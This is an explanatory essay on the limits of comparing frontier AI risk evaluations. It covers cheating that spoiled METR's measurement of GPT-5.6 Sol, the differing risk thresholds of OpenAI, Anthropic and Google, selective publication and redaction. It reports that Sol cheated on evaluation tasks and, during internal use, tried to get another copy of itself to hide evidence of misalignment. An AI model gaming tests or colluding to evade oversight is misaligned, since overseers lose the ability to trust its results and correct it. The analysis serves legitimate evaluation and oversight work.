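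METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models in software and research. It concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

The high rate of cheating is also evidence about Sol's disposition, but METR says that prompts and task wording can influence the rate. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of detected cheating therefore does not by itself show that a rival model is more honest.

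### Why rivals need the same counting rule

Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks. Model C solves 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Model D solves 60 honestly, cheats on 5 and fails 35. Their success rates depend on the rule:

| How testers count cheating | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 50% | 60% |
| Not at all | 71% | 63% |
| As success | 80% | 65% |

Model D is better under METR's standard rule, and Model C is better under the other two rules. If C's developer counted cheating as success and D's developer counted it as failure, C would appear to lead by 20 points.

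For the same reason, a rival's time horizon of 30 hours couldn't be ranked against Sol's 11.3 hours unless the testers had treated cheating in the same way. They would also have to detect it equally well, because every exploit they miss counts as a success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol's 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Even if all testers treated cheating in the same way, the interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide for a precise ranking.

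It is often better to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this for some of Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. In a setup with several agents working together, Anthropic found 11 cases where the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. After Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model got eight of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. For the single-agent setup, Anthropic counted three such cases as failures without rerunning them, so the two revised scores in the same system card follow different rules.

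## What each developer's risk levels mean

METR couldn't give a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still had to decide which safeguards the model needed. Developers make such decisions by assigning risk levels. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards, and then judge whether a new model has reached one. Each company wrote its own definitions of labels such as "High" and "Critical", so the same word can mean quite different things, and a worse-sounding label doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous model.

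### The definitions side by side

The table summarizes the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are often called CB-1 and CB-2, although the policy doesn't use those names.

| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
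|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat by itself when connected to equipment | Develops exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Fully automates AI research |
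| Anthropic, lower | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None | None |
| Anthropic, higher | CB-2: replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | None | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerates AI progress |
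| Google, Tracked | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | None | None for research speed |
| Google, Critical | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

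In biology, Google's Critical level is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. Google's level covers help to people of limited means, and OpenAI's High covers help to novices. OpenAI reserves Critical for models that could help experts do something new or that need no human at all. Matching the two companies' labels by name would therefore make Google's model look much more dangerous than Google had claimed. Google's category also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which the other two companies' biology and chemistry thresholds leave out.

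OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 match more closely, but not exactly. OpenAI asks whether a novice could create a known threat, while Anthropic asks whether someone with basic training could create and deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 differ more. A model that gave decisive help to one of the world's best specialists could meet Critical without meeting CB-2, because Anthropic asks whether the model could replace such a specialist on a team that doesn't have one. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and perhaps hundreds of people would count as such specialists.

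For AI research, the companies differ in how much acceleration they require. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it delivers a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic requires the pace of progress to double, plausibly because of automation and in a way that is likely to lead to further acceleration. This means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. Google requires only that progress has sped up "substantially".

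If AI tools tripled the pace at all three companies, the 20-week step would take nearly seven weeks. That would miss OpenAI's fivefold criterion, though the model could still qualify as a superhuman researcher. The same speed-up would probably meet Google's definition and could meet Anthropic's. Anthropic would accept a replacement for its researchers that cost up to five times as much as they do, whereas Google's automation level requires roughly comparable costs.

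These thresholds depend on the company as well as the model. OpenAI defines High by the effect on its own researchers, and Google defines its threshold by how much its own AI development has accelerated. If two companies used the same model, the one that had built it more thoroughly into its daily work could reach a level first.

### How a company decides that a model has reached a level

A risk level is a judgment, even when dozens of measurements inform it. Testers can count the vulnerabilities a model finds, but somebody has to decide what the test results imply about "additional expected harm at severe scale" in the real world.

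OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 release, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers.

Anthropic used to specify in advance which tests would determine whether a model had reached a risk threshold. In October 2024, it replaced those tests with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Anthropic now says it can't say in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide this. That helps explain why Mowshowitz found no score that would have put Mythos 5.2 over the biology threshold.

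Google uses "alert thresholds" as an early warning. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the Critical level and plans a response. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new Tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

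Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness. It requires a full outside review of a risk report that covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits important information, but Anthropic decides whether the model is past the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, can request a review in other cases.

### Precautionary and demonstrated levels

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra show how one label can stand for different states of evidence:

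- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.
- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the threshold.
- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, after further evaluations, the company believed that it did.

The conclusion became firmer over 25 days, which OpenAI attributes to having gathered more evidence. It based the September decision on public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. If OpenAI had applied Critical safeguards on 7 August and published only the word "Critical", readers couldn't have told whether it meant a suspicion or a finding.

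A precautionary level means that the model might have the capability, and a developer can assign one simply because its tests were too weak to give a clear answer. A demonstrated level means that the model has at least that capability, if the developer's evidence is sound. A precautionary "High" from one company and a demonstrated "High" from another therefore don't show that the two models are equally capable.

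The wording of an announcement is only a rough guide to whether a risk level is a precaution or a finding. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said it was "treating" all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and biology, which suggests precaution. But when OpenAI discussed Astra in August, it said it had "assessed" GPT-5.6 Sol at the High threshold for cybersecurity, which sounds more like a finding.

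Companies may also require different amounts of evidence before they assign a higher risk level. Suppose experts at two companies each think there is a 30% chance that their model can automate serious cyberattacks. Company A assigns its higher level when the chance is above 10%, and Company B does so only when it is above 50%. Only Company A's model would get the higher level, even though the experts' estimates are the same.

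### The classifications of November 2026

OpenAI concluded in the GPT-6.2 card, which Mowshowitz quotes, that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released externally, though OpenAI could have used a model at that level internally before November.

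The different risk levels for Astra and Sol are fairly good evidence that Astra is more useful for AI research, because the same company applied the same definition to both models at the same time. They don't show how much more useful Astra is, since the two models could fall just on either side of the threshold.

Mowshowitz doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident. He says he would worry more if OpenAI hadn't already rated them Critical in cybersecurity.

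Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, have the same weights, so a judgement about what one can do without safeguards also applies to the other. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Neither model has a cybersecurity level, because Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold.

GPT-6.2 Astra is rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, while Fable 5.2 has no comparable rating. Anthropic sets no formal threshold for this risk and manages it through Fable's filters instead. It calls Fable's underlying model, Mythos 5.2, its best at finding security holes, so the missing rating doesn't mean the model is weak at hacking.

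In AI research, the labels are missing at Anthropic for a different reason. Anthropic's threshold begins at full replacement of its researchers or a dramatic acceleration of progress, and it has no level for smaller amounts of help. If Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally good research assistants, Astra could be High at OpenAI for helping each researcher as much as a good engineer would, but Anthropic would have no level for the same amount of help from Mythos. Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold, for fully automating entry-level research work. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds again.

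GPT-6.2 Sol has no "High" rating in self-improvement because OpenAI assessed it against the threshold for that rating and concluded that the model was below it. This is closer to what most readers would assume a missing "High" means.

For Gemini 4, a reader should look for exactly which level Google considered and the date of the assessment. Google's framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. A later version needs another only if it has meaningfully greater capabilities and Google thinks they could undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable. If Google counted Gemini 4 Neon as a later version of a model it had already assessed, the lack of a new classification could mean that nobody repeated the full assessment. A Gemini model that hasn't reached a cybersecurity Critical Capability Level isn't necessarily below OpenAI's "High", because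 Google has no lower cyber level to report.

### Whether the higher level belongs to the more dangerous model

OpenAI declared the highest cybersecurity level in its framework for GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic declared none for Fable 5.2. Concluding from this that Astra is more dangerous in cybersecurity requires several assumptions, most of which are false or doubtful here.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk levels can be compared only where the companies use comparable definitions, and only OpenAI defines one for cybersecurity. Somebody could test Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 against that definition by checking whether it can develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Until then, readers can't infer from Anthropic's silence on the level whether the model would meet it.

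Even if companies shared a definition, their risk labels would be comparable only if they tested equally thoroughly and required equally strong evidence. Weak elicitation can leave a capable model without a label, and a cautious company may apply one before it has proof.

The argument also depends on each developer announcing a level whenever its model reaches it. A missing label is less reassuring from a developer that often fails to do so. Suppose half of all new models exceed some threshold, and no developer declares a level falsely. A candid developer declares 90% of its models that exceed the threshold, and a reticent developer declares 40%. If the candid developer's model has no label, the chance that it exceeds the threshold is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. For the reticent developer, it is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 38%.

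Finally, how dangerous a model is depends on its safeguards and disposition as well as its capabilities. OpenAI's cyber rating covers only what Astra can do with suitable tools and access, and the company says it has applied its strongest safeguards yet to both GPT-6.2 models.

The opposite reading is that the company declaring the higher level is being more honest. Mowshowitz reads Astra's self-improvement rating this way. He thinks the model's capabilities made the rating predictable, and he credits OpenAI for admitting it "rather than dodging". But he doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough to control the risk when they matter most.

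This reading is plausible, but the self-improvement rating is weaker evidence of candour than it may appear. The only safeguard OpenAI requires for a High rating in self-improvement is a standard of security controls that a High rating in biology also requires. Astra was already rated High in biology, so the new rating formally added almost nothing to OpenAI's obligations. Saying that a model can do the work of a research engineer may even be good advertising.

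The Critical rating in cybersecurity is more persuasive because OpenAI had a strong reason to choose High instead. Under its framework, a Critical model requires safeguards even during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Still, OpenAI's candour about Astra doesn't show that Anthropic was less candid about Fable. Anthropic had published a policy without a cybersecurity threshold months before Fable 5.2 came out.

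### When the thresholds themselves change

A model can also fall below a threshold because its developer moved the threshold. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 in version 3.3 of its policy. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, summarises both versions in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The older definition focused on a model that assists "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the newer one, a model has to be able to replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish.

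Mowshowitz argues that this change raised the threshold. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 called the change a clarification rather than a substantive revision. However, Anthropic (2026) says in its policy updates that it "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern".

The wording mostly supports Mowshowitz. Suppose a model saves a team of experts two years of work but can't design the weapon's biological agent, so the team still needs a leading specialist. That model might well have crossed the older threshold, but it doesn't cross the newer one. Anthropic can defend the change even if it makes the threshold harder to reach, because "assisting" a team is vague enough to cover almost any useful model. If Anthropic had always meant help that replaces a specialist, the new text makes that clearer. The newer definition also assumes a well-resourced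 team, so the model has to supply less of the other help the team needs.

In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 under the newer definition. This doesn't show that the model would have fallen short under the older one. For the same reason, a result of "below CB-2" in both April and November isn't evidence that the danger has stayed the same.

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its AI research threshold. In February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later. In April, it clarified that a doubled rate of progress referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it addressed the case where AI speeds up research while progress from other sources slows.

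Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools double that pace, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic wouldn't consider this a dramatic acceleration, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI. This is a reasonable way to detect runaway progress, but it also means that Anthropic's researchers could come to depend heavily on AI without the company declaring the threshold crossed on this ground.

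The other two companies revise their levels too. In 2025, OpenAI reduced its framework to two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of Critical levels in September 2025, and Google added the Tracked levels in April 2026. A Gemini model that reaches the Tracked level for biology and chemistry would have had no formal label for the same capability a year earlier.

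Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In November, OpenAI was still classifying its models as High and Critical. A company knows most about what a threshold should measure when its models get close to it, but it also has the most to gain from moving the threshold then. Developers could reduce suspicion about such changes by rating one release under both the old and new wording. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its policy, so outsiders can at least see which words changed.

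## What developers choose to publish

A system card can mislead even when every figure in it is correct, because the developer chooses which figures to publish. Readers can check a rewritten threshold against the old wording, but they have no such comparison when a developer runs a test and leaves the result out of the card.

A developer can omit a test, drop one that its previous card carried, choose which models to set beside its own, choose the metric or the subset of questions, or remove findings from an outside group's report. There can be a good reason for each of these, and usually a way to keep readers informed anyway:

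| Choice | A legitimate reason | What the developer could publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Omit a test | The details could help someone build a weapon | The overall result, with a statement from an outside group that saw the details |
| Drop a test from the previous card | Leading models all score near the maximum | One last score and the reason for stopping |
| Choose comparators | Nobody has run the rival model under the same conditions | The reason for each choice, and a human score where one exists |
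| Choose the metric or subset | Some questions are faulty, or one metric suits the task better | Results on both versions |
| Redact outside findings | Trade secrets | The kind of information removed, and which conclusions depend on it |

### How a tie becomes ten to nil

Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests, and only chance decides which of them scores higher on each. Each model will win about ten tests, and between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time. If Model A's developer publishes only the tests that A won, its table will show about ten wins and no losses.

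Those ten wins would be strong evidence if the developer had run only ten tests, because A would win all ten about once in 1,024 tries if the two models were equal. With 20 tests, A would win ten on average by chance. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't tell which case applies.

Selection also exaggerates the lead. If the two models are equally safe and the gap on each test has a standard error of 2 points, A's average lead on the tests it wins will be about 1.6 points, and its lead on its best test will be about 3.7 points. A's developer could open its launch post with that 3.7-point lead.

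Developers can also make a model look safer by choosing which metrics to publish. Suppose a developer compares its model, A, with an equally safe model on 20 tests. Each test has two metrics, such as tasks fully completed and partial credit, and the developer publishes whichever favours A. If the two metrics were independent, A would come out ahead on at least one of them 75% of the time, or on about 15 of the 20 tests. Metrics on the same test usually agree, so the real number would be between 10 and 15.

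Published results can favor a developer's own model even if no one is dishonest. Staff who see their model lose a test they expected it to win will probably look for a fault in the setup, and they may well find one. They have less reason to look when the model wins.

### Examples from published cards

Bowen and colleagues found that DeepSeek published no safety tests at all for R1. An omission that complete is easy to notice, but one missing test in a 200-page card is much harder to spot, especially if the developer never announced that it would run that test.

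OpenAI dropped its persuasion tests in 2025. Its cards for o1 and GPT-4.5 had included tests of how well the models could persuade people. In April it removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and the card for o3 that month had no chapter on the subject. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and its investigations of misuse, but readers could no longer compare o3 with o1 on persuasion.

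Saturation is often a good reason to drop a test, but it is less convincing for safety tests. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and its developer then retires the test, outsiders won't know if the next model refuses only 90%.

A reader's impression of a model's scores can depend on what they are compared with. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that it did somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether that was worrying. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. On one of the six, a virology test, the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison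 favors the model.

On the same virology test, the choice of metric determined whether o3 looked more capable than the older o1. When OpenAI asked for the single right answer from a list, both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. In SecureBio's own tests of that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version could probably no longer distinguish between these models.

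SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for ignoring it. OpenAI also made a different biology test harder by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, and it explained the change clearly. Still, the virology result is a good reason to ask for more than one version of a test when a developer reports "no improvement" in a dangerous skill.

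### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test concerns, what score would raise or settle the concern, and a sample question.
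- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, and who or what marks the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried.
- **Performance:** typical and best scores, a measure of uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or why a human score wouldn't be useful.
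- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and whether anyone disagreed.

At most 23 of the criteria apply to a single test, because some are alternatives that depend, for example, on whether people or an AI model graded the answers. STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so even a useless test could get a perfect score if it were fully described.

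McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that a developer leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body. Under the standard's scoring rules, this counts as reporting the details.

Reed and colleagues then applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. For most tests, two analysts independently scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, but only one analyst did the initial scoring for the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

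The figures below count the criteria that a report satisfied at least partially for a given test:

| Report | Test | Criteria met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported test | 5 of 19 | 26% |

No developer's best-documented test satisfied much more than half the checklist. The gaps differed between developers, so each could have filled some of its own by reporting the same details as a competitor. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partially satisfied by at least one test in the three reports, and eight were fully satisfied. On the virology test, for instance, only Google gave confidence intervals, but it omitted the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

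All three reports failed the same seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence that would have overturned its conclusions. The missing sample questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic reported results on 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning.

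These scores don't rank the models by safety, and they are weak evidence of how the companies rank now. Reed and colleagues examined one report per company from a single spring, and chose companies that were already unusually open. All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were grading the reports against their own standard. They acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement, and they had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

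Two cards may have no tests in common even if both developers report every result. The Evaluation Cards study of June 2026 covered 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. That is about 17 results per model, and at most 2.8% of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairings of a model with a benchmark. If the results were scattered at random, two models would share about half a benchmark on average. Leading models share more because developers concentrate on popular tests. Many results are missing for ordinary reasons. Few people would pay, for example, to run a new coding test on an old, small model. But readers can't tell from a missing result whether nobody ran the test or somebody ran it and disliked the result.

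### METR's investigation at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work on AI. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anybody has prepared safeguards for them. The study was unusually deep for an outside study of an AI company, but Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from it.

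METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training methods, computing power, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, according to passages from METR's report quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

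METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check. METR was highly uncertain about it and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of the team also disagreed with one another.

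The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other figures were available from the same investigation or from Anthropic's own documents:

| Measure | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own work, in informal polls on Slack | up to 12 times |
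| Index, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times |
| Index, as given in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's acceleration figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR could include newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. People who read only the system cards would miss that part of the acceleration.

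The 1.4 is harder to dismiss. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their index scores suggested, which would make recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates how unsure a reader should be.

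METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't achieved the speed-up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI had helped mostly by assisting researchers and had done little fully autonomous research so far. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

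### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The version METR submitted was about 100 pages long.

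Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended them in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and worsen the danger METR was studying.

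This argument is serious, because a list of the methods that doubled a company's rate of progress would be valuable to its rivals, and faster progress everywhere would leave less time for safety work. But it also applies to nearly everything of interest in an investigation like this one, including evidence that might embarrass the company. Outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material was a roadmap. METR also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same evidence might have reached a different estimate.

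METR's report roughly follows what McCaslin and colleagues recommend for hazardous details. An independent group saw the evidence, described in general terms what was missing, and stood by its conclusions, which is much better than leaving a gap unexplained. But this approach works best for a simple fact, such as whether a model passed a test. METR had to make a difficult judgement from conflicting evidence, and the public has to take that judgement largely on trust. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

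The investigation also let METR compare something Anthropic had published with the private original. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report from August, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

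*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

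The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's policy is also roughly a doubling, so the doubt Anthropic left out mattered most. Admitting that doubt probably would not have helped a competitor.

In October 2025, METR found Anthropic's redactions to a pilot risk report justified on balance and accurately marked. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted that it relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) judged that this report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

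### OpenAI's review of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had spoiled its time-horizon measurement, came out under different terms:

| | Anthropic, August to October | OpenAI, June |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Internal data on training, computing power, staff and unreleased models, plus interviews | One model in two versions, its raw chain of thought, some benchmark scores and incidents, and answers to a questionnaire |
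| The company's power over the text | Could redact any non-public information | Had to approve the post, and could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information |
| What METR could publish regardless | Its broadest conclusions, and the fact that redactions had occurred | Anything that depended only on public information |
| What happened | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | METR changed no conclusions and made no changes it considered problematic |

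METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation only for confidential information. METR says OpenAI kept to this. But because OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions, METR warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI removed less than Anthropic did, but this doesn't show that it was more open, because METR had seen far less at OpenAI and so there was less to remove. A company that never let outsiders see anything sensitive would have nothing to redact. Anthropic's written terms also gave METR firmer protection, because METR could always reveal that something was missing.

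The Anthropic investigation can't be used to rank the two companies on AI research either, because METR's estimate that progress has doubled applies only to Anthropic. Without a similar study of OpenAI or Google, readers don't know whether those companies are accelerating less, as much or more.

### Why the fuller report can look worse

Suppose two equally safe models each have a 10% chance of a troubling result on any given test. If one developer publishes 40 tests and the other 10, the first will report about four troubling results and the second about one. The second has a 35% chance of reporting none, compared with 1.5% for the first. An article that lists the worst findings from each card will make the more open developer's model look much more dangerous.

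Dividing the number of problems found by the number of tests corrects for developers running different numbers of tests, if both published everything they ran. It doesn't help if one developer ran 40 tests and published only the ten with the best results. Readers would then see a low rate of problems, with no sign that 30 tests had been left out.

Reports of incidents inside a company also depend on whether the developer looks for them. One that doesn't look will have none to report, and its system card will look better as a result. OpenAI told METR about cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI knew about these cases because it monitored its internal use extensively. It had also avoided training the model's chain of thought to look good, which makes the model less likely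 to learn to hide its intentions. METR counted both practices, and OpenAI's willingness to share the incidents, in the company's favour.

A model that tries to conceal misconduct is still a problem, even if its developer reports it honestly. To compare it with another model, readers need to know whether the other developer looked equally hard for the same behaviour. If that developer did and found less, its model is probably better in that respect. If it published nothing on the subject, the result for its model is unknown, and a table should show it as unknown rather than as zero.

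If journalists and customers punish the company that publishes the longest list of problems, other companies will learn to publish shorter lists.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a legal minimum for what large developers publish. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries, in a system card or elsewhere, of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

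A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years. These terms are close to what METR negotiated for itself at Anthropic. But the rule applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, which wouldn't normally include an outside group's report.

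The law leaves most of the choices in this section to developers. It doesn't prescribe a common set of tests, comparators or metrics, and a summary can omit a good deal without being false. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to the releases of November 2026.

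## What timing does to a comparison

A developer that publishes every result it has can still report only what it knows on that day. It can compare its new model only with rivals already available, and some of the most useful evidence about the model appears weeks or months later.

### How fast a comparison goes out of date

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it compared the model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable scored 49.1% on the programming test FrontierCode 2.0, Astra 42.8% and Carbon 41.1%, according to the-geek.ru's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the comparison no longer covered OpenAI's best model. The Carbon score may also come from a preview version, because Google announced the general release a day after Anthropic's launch (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

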